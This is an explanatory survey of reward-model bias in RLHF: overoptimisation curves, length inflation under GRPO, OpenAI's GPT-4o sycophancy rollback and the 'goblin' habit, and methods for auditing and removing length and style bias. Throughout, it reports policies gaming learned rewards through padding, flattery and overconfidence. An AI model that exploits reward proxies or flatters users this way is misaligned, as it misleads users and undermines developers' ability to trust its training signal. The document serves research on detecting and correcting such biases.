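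Changing the reward model's training data also had mixed effects on the policy. On Stack, balancing the pairs by length led to answers averaging 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO, and the policy beat the standard one in 57 per cent of comparisons. But a weaker correlation between length and score in the reward model doesn't guarantee shorter answers from the policy. On RLCD, random pairing weakened that correlation, yet the resulting policy averaged 112 tokens per answer against the standard policy's 94, and won only 44 per cent of comparisons with it.

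### Watching the true reward fall

Comparing a policy only before and after training doesn't show whether quality rose at first and then declined. That requires measuring the true reward throughout training, and collecting enough human judgements to do so would be expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human choices for InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of these labels and optimised policies against the proxies. They could score any answer with both the gold model and the proxy, and so see when the two scores diverged.

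The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted two formulas for the gain in gold score:

- best-of-N: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The values of a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a is how fast the gold score rises at first, and b is how quickly further optimisation stops raising it. For best-of-N with a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. With 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gain falls to 0.75, so the extra sampling makes the chosen answers worse.

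Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000. They were less sure of the formula for reinforcement learning, which can't be right close to the starting point because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, and more training pairs led to better gold scores. A larger policy started from a higher gold score, but its score peaked at about the same distance. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

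The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it used GPT-3 models, with proxies of at most 3 billion parameters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They find that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of preference pairs and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. If M is the limit, going from 10,000 pairs to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 12 per cent. Allowing the policy to move further without collecting more pairs adds nothing, and it risks overoptimisation.

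Neither study can detect a bias that the gold model shares with its proxies. Suppose the gold model adds 0.1 points per 100 tokens and a proxy learns to add 0.15. When a policy pads an answer with 200 useless tokens, the proxy score rises by 0.3 and the gold score by 0.2. The experiment then counts two thirds of the proxy's increase as real improvement, though the padding helps no reader. If the proxy copied the gold model's bias exactly, the padding would not appear as an error. Gao and colleagues say that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The length preferences of InstructGPT's annotators would be one such mismatch, so the curves may understate how much reward a policy can gain by writing longer answers that are no better.

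### Length growth under GRPO

More recent models still lengthen their answers when trained on a learned reward. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena, using the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. After 400 training steps, the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, had grown from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

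*Cliff* (2026) argues that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, GRPO pushes towards longer answers if and only if the correct answers in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. This is because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame. The paper concludes that a policy can't exploit length in this setting, because GRPO reinforces extra length only if longer answers are more often correct. That conclusion depends on a checker that judges only correctness. With a learned reward, the same reasoning implies that answers will grow whenever the higher-scoring ones in a group are longer, even if they scored higher because of their length.

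The KL penalty did little to stop this because Li and colleagues set its coefficient to only 0.001. With that coefficient, the formula for the best policy would give odds of about 148 to 1 in favor of a response that scores just 0.005 points higher than another. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but a coefficient this small can restrain the policy only slightly.

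A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for length from the score. Li and colleagues object that the policy can then earn reward by writing less, even when the answer is poor. In their experiments, additive penalties of every strength they tried led to a rapid drop in length and a worse task reward. Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the score R of each answer by a factor that depends on its length ℓ and the average length ℓ̄ in its group:

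rescaled score = R / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. At α = 0.33, the value used for mathematics and code, cutting an answer from the average length to half of it raises the rescaled score from 0.68 to 0.77 if the original score was 0.9, but only from 0.075 to 0.086 if it was 0.1. A subtracted penalty that made the same cut worth 0.1 points would help both answers equally and double the bad answer's score. Multiplication rewards brevity mainly when the answer is already good. Comparing lengths within the group also allows for prompts that need long answers.

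For chat, the researchers set α at only 0.00133, so an answer of twice the average length loses about 0.13 per cent more of its score than an average one. This can still change the ranking because they compute R by subtracting the reward model's score for a reference answer and applying the logistic function, which brings R between 0 and 1. Suppose an average-length answer ties with the reference and one twice as long beats it by a point. They receive 0.50 and 0.73, and the rescaling makes almost no difference. If they instead beat the reference by 7 and 8 points, they receive 0.9991 and 0.9997, and after rescaling the shorter answer scores higher, at 0.9978 against 0.9970. The adjustment therefore begins to decide the ranking once answers score far above the reference. This fits Li and colleagues' observation that answers first grew longer and then became shorter as the policy improved.

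| | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GRPO with rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length, but the Arena-Hard-Auto scores are not. Plain GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's Arena-Hard-Auto score by 19 points and lowered its AlpacaEval score by 6. The two benchmarks use different prompts, but if the policy had exploited length, one would expect its gain to disappear when scores are corrected for length. With rescaling, both models improved on both benchmarks. Qwen3-8B's answers to Arena-Hard-Auto were only seven tokens longer on average than before training, so length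 can't explain its gain from 77.2 to 92.8.

Formatting or tone might explain part of it. Rescaling leaves the reward model unchanged, so if it gives higher scores to lists or a confident tone, that bias still affects the policy. A policy that can no longer increase its reward through length may exploit another bias instead, as happened when one length penalty produced overconfidence.

### Style habits in released models

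OpenAI has described two cases in which a reward changed the style of models it had already released. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This early assessment did not isolate the effect of any one change.

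The formula for the best policy shows why reweighting rewards could have such a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points lower than a plain one, and user ratings score it 0.4 points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.23 lower, and at β = 0.05 the policy is about 100 times as likely to give the plain answer. With equal weights, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.05 higher, and the policy is 2.7 times as likely to give it.

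The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

The more recent case has a clearer link to a particular reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than outputs for the same tasks that did not. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in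 ChatGPT's other answers.

The habit also spread to prompts where the reward did not apply. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same network for all of them, so a style it learns for some prompts can appear in others. During training, creature words became more common without the Nerdy instructions by nearly the same proportion as with them. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for later fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than its predecessor, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

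## How can one tell whether a bias has been removed?

Developers usually check a correction to a reward model on a fixed set of answers, called the audit distribution. The policy then trains on the corrected score and generates its own answers, called the policy-induced distribution, which may be quite different. A reward model can pass the usual checks on the audit distribution while the policy trained on it gets worse.

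### Correlation between score and length

The simplest check is to pool answers to many prompts and calculate the correlation between score and length. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to each of two prompts, and the longer answer is better both times because it includes a step that the shorter one lacks.

| Prompt | Answer | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
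| A | Incomplete | 100 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| A | Complete | 200 | 1.2 | −0.48 |
| B | Incomplete | 300 | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| B | Complete | 400 | 3.2 | −0.16 |

The correlation between length and the original score is 0.93, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.84 points per 100 words. Subtracting that amount from each score brings the correlation to exactly zero. But the complete answer, which ranked first for both prompts under the original scores, now ranks last for both.

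Most of the original correlation came from the two-point gap between the prompts, which affects neither the rankings nor the best policy. If prompt B's scores were all 2 points lower, the line would rise by only 0.04 points per 100 words, and subtracting it would not change either ranking. The size of the correction therefore depends on per-prompt constants that training does not determine.

Lamparth and colleagues give a version that avoids this problem by subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting the line. But it doesn't separate length from quality. In the example, the complete answer is always the longer one, so the line attributes to length the points that the reward model gave for completeness. The slope becomes 0.2 points per 100 words, and correcting for it would leave the two answers to each prompt tied.

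### Pairs that differ only in length

Matched pairs address that confusion by holding quality fixed. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give an example from the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. A correct one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat, which mentioned quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66. With β at 0.05, the best policy would multiply the odds of the padded wrong answer against the correct one by about 37.

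The two wrong answers are close to a matched pair, so comparing them reveals the bonus for the extra clause. Without that bonus, the correct answer would lead by only 0.01 points, and almost any other bias, such as a slight preference for a confident tone, could decide the ranking. A test that varies only length can't detect this problem.

Matched pairs also cover only the lengths the tester chose. A reward model might score answers of 100 and 150 words equally and still give a large bonus to answers of 2,000 words. Few audit answers are that long, but a policy trained on the reward model may end up producing answers of that length.

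### RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues built the RM-Bench benchmark to test whether a reward model can detect an error when style favours the wrong answer. It has more than 1,300 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, so a reward model can't succeed by preferring answers from a stronger model. The researchers induced factual errors in the chat answers and had people check them. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong solution.

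GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which the benchmark groups into three conditions:

- Easy: the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
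- Hard: the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that ignored style would do equally well in all three. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that four of the tested models got right, where guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
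| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork had the best overall average of the nearly 40 models tested in 2024, but did slightly worse than chance in the Hard condition. Its Hard accuracy was 28.4 per cent in mathematics and 30.7 per cent in code. SOLAR, a chat model used as a reward model, has the opposite bias and did better when the correct answer was the plainer one. A high Hard score therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores style. A developer could raise the Hard score by penalising length heavily, but this would lower the Easy score.

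The conditions differ in more than style. The concise versions are summaries, and in chat they average 40 tokens, while the detailed incorrect answers average 406 in plain text and 489 with Markdown. A reward model that scores the long answer higher despite its error may be rewarding the accurate information around it. That is clearly a mistake when a mathematics answer reaches the wrong result, but if an answer to an open question has one false detail, some readers might prefer it too. The Normal condition isn't perfectly balanced for length either, since detailed correct answers in chat average 351 tokens, 55 fewer than the incorrect ones.

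Liu and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench predicts how well policies perform. They took four reward models trained on different preference datasets, each with its own PPO policy, and compared the reward models' benchmark scores with the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat also produced policies whose scores fell less when an evaluation controlled for style. These results are encouraging, but they are thin evidence for the strong correlation claimed in the paper's abstract, because the researchers tested only four reward models and used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code.

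### Adjusting the evaluation of the policy

Other tests examine the policy's own answers and adjust the result for length. AlpacaEval has a language model compare a policy's answers with a baseline model's, so a policy can raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model being tested and the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction for answers of equal length. For example, if a policy wins 60 per cent of comparisons (log-odds of 0.41) and the regression attributes 0.5 in log-odds to its longer answers, the corrected log-odds are −0.09, which is a win rate of about 48 per cent.

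The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ordering of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. But Arena voters also tend to choose longer and more formatted answers, so close agreement with them can't show that the length bias is gone. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate still varied from 23 to 29 per cent depending on how long it was told to make its answers. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, because an answer can be too short to be useful, but a developer could also exploit it.

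Chatbot Arena has applied similar controls to its human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that model rankings changed after controlling for length and Markdown, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for emoji count and emotional tone. In the notes on Arena's sentiment control, the researchers acknowledge that the analysis is observational, so if better answers also tend to be more positive, the adjustment may remove some credit for quality.

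Unlike RM-Bench, these evaluations would detect a policy that has drifted away from the audit set. But they adjust only for listed features, so a policy that starts to write shorter answers and sound more certain may get full credit for the change. The results also depend on the judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

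### What a correction can do

Lamparth and colleagues work out in general what can happen when a developer removes one bias from a reward model. They start from a list of features, such as length, confidence and the number of correct steps, and define the reward model's linear reliance on them as

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ r]

Here Φ is the column of feature values for an answer, r is its score, and the averages are over the audit distribution. The entries of g are the coefficients of a multiple regression of the score on the features. If the entry for length is 0.3, the fitted score rises by 0.3 for each additional unit of length among audit answers with the same values of the other features.

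The standard correction for feature i subtracts its fitted contribution:

corrected score = r − gᵢφᵢ

Running the same regression on the corrected scores gives a coefficient of exactly zero for feature i and leaves the others unchanged. A developer who estimates a bias on the audit set, subtracts it and then tests for it on the same set will therefore always find that it is gone. This test checks only that the subtraction was done correctly, so the developer learns nothing about the policy from it.

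The researchers classify the outcome by comparing the best policy for the original score with the best policy for the corrected score, keeping the starting model and β the same. They check whether the average true reward changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed.

| Average true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
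| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

If a length correction makes a policy's answers shorter and more accurate but also more flattering, it has improved the answers while increasing another bias. This is easy to mistake for a complete success, because an evaluation of quality measures the improvement but not the flattery. If the answers had become shorter and more flattering but no more accurate, the correction would only have replaced one bias with another.

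Overcorrection has two causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case a fraction of the correction will work better. Or the feature may have carried real information, as length does in proofs, and then even a small correction may lower the true reward. Trying several fractions of the correction helps to tell the two causes apart.

The outcome can also depend on which audit set the developer used to estimate the correction. Lamparth and colleagues show this with a simulated score that includes both length and its square, measured from the starting model's average. On audit answers with that average length, the reliance is 1, and subtracting it leads to harmful substitution. On answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the score mostly falls as length increases, so the reliance is −1.4. Subtracting it adds a bonus for length, and the result is a contaminated success. This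 can't happen if the score is an exact weighted sum of the listed features, because every audit set then gives the same coefficients, but real reward models are not that simple.

### Why no score on the audit set is enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a test that uses only the audit distribution cannot, in general, distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every audit answer. Such tests include ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs, correlations with length and all three RM-Bench conditions.

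The proof constructs four cases that look identical on the audit set and end differently. Measure length, confidence and correctness in standard deviations from their averages, and let

score = length + confidence + correctness

The true reward is correctness alone. Length, confidence and correctness are unrelated in the audit set, so the reliance on each is 1, and correcting for length leaves confidence + correctness. The cases differ only in how length relates to confidence and correctness in the starting model's answers.

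If those features follow a normal distribution, optimisation shifts only their averages, as in the earlier example of answer lengths. A bonus of one point per unit of length moves the average of every other feature by its correlation with length, divided by β. Removing the bonus reverses that movement. With β = 1, the four cases are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
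|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting model's long answers tend to be hedged and slightly more accurate. The length bonus had kept the policy's confidence lower, so removing it makes the policy more confident and less accurate. Any test calculated from the audit answers gives the same result for all four rows, because the answers and their scores, features and true rewards are the same in every row.

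The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, so confidence falls in its example of substitution. This counts as substitution because the definition covers a change in either direction. That is a weakness of the definition, since a correction that reduced a second bias without affecting the true reward would also count as substitution. The theorem doesn't depend on this weakness, because the construction works equally well with a correlation of −0.5, as in the table, where the policy moves towards the second bias.

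The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Normal distributions and weighted sums make the calculation exact but aren't essential to the argument. The proof does require the audit answers to come from a different distribution than the starting model's. A developer who audits the starting model's own answers and knows β can estimate what the best policy would do by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). That estimate becomes unreliable when the policy favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, which is likely under heavy optimisation. Public benchmarks use fixed answers from other models, so the theorem applies to them. Lamparth and colleagues cite a published comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

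A correction also changes the scale of the scores. In the example, removing length reduces the standard deviation of the audit scores from 1.73 to 1.41, which affects the policy much as raising β would. If features are correlated, the scale can increase instead. So when confidence changes after a length correction, a developer can't tell whether the policy has moved towards a different bias or the reward is influencing it more or less strongly. Rescaling the corrected scores to their original standard deviation separates the two explanations.

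### What would be enough

The companion theorem states that it is sufficient to test the best policy before the correction and the best policy after it. One can always identify the outcome from the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature under each policy. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those averages define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure.

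Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N or a short round of PPO or GRPO against the corrected reward model, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. They also recommend at least two starting models from different families, since the theorem's four cases differ only in the starting model. Averages over a finite number of answers will always change slightly, so they treat a difference as real only if it exceeds its margin of error. Checking many features this way will produce some false alarms, which they accept to miss fewer cases of substitution.

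Someone still has to measure the true reward and list the spurious features in advance. The researchers acknowledge that a clean result rules out substitution only among the features measured. Averages can also miss a change, because the average may stay the same if half of a policy's answers become more confident and the other half less so.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

To see whether substitution occurs in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

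| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per answer | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The AUROC is the probability that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help tell them apart. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training with the learned reward but without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged from the original model, so the penalty caused the changes.

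A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success, but Lamparth and colleagues classify it as harmful substitution. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models give unhedged answers higher scores because they sound confident.

The experiment provides stronger evidence that the penalty had an effect than that this explanation is right. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The penalty might have lowered accuracy directly, for example by leading the model to omit reasoning that had helped it, in which case part of the loss would be due to overcorrection. The researchers also fixed the size of the penalty in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length, so it may have been too strong. TriviaQA accuracy is a proxy for the true reward and doesn't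 measure whether answers to the UltraFeedback prompts became less useful. The results come from one small policy and one reward model.

Penalising length might also favour agreement with the user. In a separate analysis, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that did not, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. But this is a correlation in existing answers, and sycophancy did not rise significantly in the GRPO experiment.

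### Published corrections under optimisation

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections on five reward models, selecting answers by best-of-N. One fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. The other, by Fein and colleagues, removes length information from the reward model's hidden state.

On AlpacaEval prompts, the curve reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four state-of-the-art reward models all had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were further from zero than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models had positive correlations within prompts after the correction, and for the same four models these were larger than before. The problem in the invented table at the start of the section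 therefore also occurs in working reward models. The correction fitted differences between prompts, while best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt.

The effects on quality were mixed. The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate fell below its original level in two cases and rose in two others, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case. Only two of the declines exceeded the margin of error. The researchers did not track other biases in these tests, so they can't say whether the declines came from overcorrection or substitution. The correction by Fein and colleagues still improved results for four of the five reward models. The experiment therefore shows that the pooled correlation can't identify the length corrections that fail, but it gives no reason to think that most of them do. The tests used only best-of-N, which is a milder form of optimization than training a policy.

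Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, including the two corrections they had re-tested, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Another twelve measured the trained policy and reported an improvement, but did not report the effect on a stated list of other biases. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

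No work in the survey therefore provided enough evidence to confirm a success. Lamparth and colleagues set this standard of evidence themselves, after most of these works had appeared. Some of the twelve reported improvements may well be clean successes even though none met the standard.

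## How well do corrections aimed directly at length or style work?

Most published corrections target a bias the developer has already identified, usually length. The simplest subtracts a fixed penalty per character, such as 0.001 points, so a 1,000-character answer loses one point. Reward models differ in the scale of their scores and how strongly they favour length, so a penalty that suits one may be far too large for another. More complex methods estimate how much of each score is due to length and remove only that part.

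### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of two parts:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the length of the answer in characters, b(ℓ) is the bonus for that length, and r* is the score without the bonus. The bonus is estimated as the average score of answers of about the same length. Suppose answer A has 1,500 characters and scores 3.0, while answer B has 500 characters and scores 2.5. If answers of about 1,500 characters average 2.2 and those of about 500 average 1.4, A's estimated bonus is 0.8 points larger than B's. Subtracting this difference turns A's lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.3.

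The result depends on what counts as "about the same length", since a narrow range contains few answers and a wide one blurs the curve. Huang and colleagues therefore use LOWESS, a standard smoothing method. At each length, it takes a set fraction of the data, gives the answers closest in length the most weight, and fits a straight line through them. It then repeats the fit with less weight on answers whose scores lie far from the curve. The method requires no human labels or retraining, and it corrects 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. The curve can also fit a length bonus that levels off. If extra length stops raising the score at 2,000 characters, a fixed penalty per character would still keep growing beyond that point.

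The correction raised the average RewardBench score across 33 reward models by 3.11 points. Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose preference pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on the pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate improved in all four combinations of policy and reward model they tried.

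The method assumes that answers of any two lengths are equally good on average. If a dataset contains many proofs, and the longer ones are more often complete, the curve will include reward that the longer proofs earned, and the correction will remove it. The gain on RewardBench suggests that this did less harm there than the length bias had, but that may not hold for other prompts. The researchers also fitted each curve to the benchmark's own 5,970 answers, so they did not test whether a curve fitted on one set of answers works on another. The curve also pools answers to different prompts, which is why the correction failed among answers to the same prompt when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested it.

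*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced FiMi-RM, which also learns a non-linear curve relating length to reward.

### Giving length its own score

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, build the correction into the training of the reward model. They give the last layer two outputs instead of one: a quality score Q and a length score L, both calculated from the same hidden state. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum Q + L. A second loss applies to the two scores separately:

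|ρ(Q, ℓ)| − ρ(L, ℓ)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of training answers, and ℓ is the length in tokens. This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when Q is uncorrelated with length and L is perfectly correlated with it. The developer then discards L and trains the policy on Q alone.

The earlier example of 100 preference pairs shows why two scores are better than one. The best prediction there added 0.62 for the longer answer and 0.85 for the answer the model estimated to be better. A model with a single score would have to drop the 0.62 to become independent of length, and would then predict people's choices less well. With two scores, L can hold the 0.62 and Q the 0.85.

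The example also shows a drawback of the second loss. The longer answer was better in 65 of the 100 pairs, so an estimate that is right 70 per cent of the time favours the longer answer in 56 of them. Q would therefore still correlate slightly with length, and the second loss would push training to remove that correlation too, even though it reflects real quality.

A zero correlation across a batch doesn't guarantee that Q ignores length, either. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 words to one prompt score 1.0 and 1.2, and answers of 300 and 400 words to another prompt score 0.9 and 1.1. The correlation over all four is exactly zero, but the longer answer to each prompt scores 0.2 higher. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so training could satisfy the second loss by shifting these constants while keeping the length bonus within each prompt.

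The behaviour of the trained policies suggests that this was not the main effect. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings, had language models compare their answers with the starting model's, and plotted the results against average length, so that a policy could not look better just by writing more. At a given length, policies trained on Q did better than policies trained on an ordinary reward model. This held both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each sampled answer with the one the policy produces by always choosing its most likely next token. It also held even though the search over settings was larger for the ordinary reward models and included capping the reward and subtracting a length penalty.

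The same experiments tested simpler remedies. A larger KL penalty kept answers short but lowered their win scores. Tightening PPO's limit on each update raised win scores by about 2.5 points at a given length. A length penalty also helped, though less than the two-score method. Chen and colleagues point out that the right penalty size changes during training, because the relation between reward and length shifts as the policy's answers change.

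Comparing policies at equal length is stronger evidence than a falling correlation between reward and length, because it uses the answers the policy writes. But the comparison accounted only for length, so a policy that switched from extra words to extra formatting (bias substitution) could also have done well with the judges.

### Hiding length from the hidden state

Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship between score and length follows a straight line. A reward model that scores medium-length answers highest, and short and long ones lower, may have a correlation of zero and still be biased. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore propose DIR, a method that penalises mutual information instead. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another,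 and it is zero only if the two are independent.

Mutual information is hard to calculate for a hidden state with thousands of coordinates, so DIR uses an approximation. For each preference pair i, let hᵢ be the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers, and let bᵢ be a label that records whether the chosen answer is the longer one. A small classifier learns to predict bᵢ from hᵢ. Writing p for the probability that it gives, the penalty is the average over all pairs in the batch of

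log p(bᵢ | hᵢ) − average over j of log p(bⱼ | hᵢ)

The first term is high when the classifier predicts the pair's own label well, and the second measures how well the same prediction fits the labels of the batch as a whole. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in half of the pairs and the classifier always gives the right label a probability of 0.9. The first term is −0.11, the second is −1.20, and the penalty is 1.10. If the hidden states gave no clue to which answer is longer, the classifier could do no better than 0.5, and the penalty would be zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and adjusting the reward model to reduce

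Bradley-Terry loss + λ · penalty

The score is calculated from the hidden state, so if the hidden state held no information about the label, the score couldn't either. However, Li, Cheng and colleagues found exact lengths too hard to predict from the hidden state, so they label responses only as longer or shorter. This makes the method less general, because a difference of 5 tokens counts as much as a difference of 500.

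The researchers trained reward models on a Skywork dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench. The correlation was 0.533 for a plain Bradley-Terry model, even though chosen answers in the training data were shorter on average than rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). They conclude that the Bradley-Terry objective itself tends to produce a preference for length.

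The averages only weakly support that conclusion. If every chosen answer had 600 tokens, nine rejected answers had 500 and a tenth had 3,000, the rejected answers would average 750 tokens even though the longer answer won nine times out of ten. The preference could also come from the language model the reward model was built on. Some of the correlation may not be bias, since the longer versions in RM-Bench contain more information and scores pooled across prompts include arbitrary constants.

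DIR reduced the correlation between length and score only to 0.468. Length accounted for 28 per cent of the variance in score before the correction and 22 per cent after it. This was the lowest figure of any method the researchers tested, but the scores were still far from independent of length.

Increasing λ from 1 to 10 had a much larger effect. The table shows accuracy in the three RM-Bench conditions, which differ in whether the correct or the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

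| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR, λ = 1 | 88.9 | 73.6 | 47.9 |
| DIR, λ = 10 | 74.9 | 71.3 | 64.4 |

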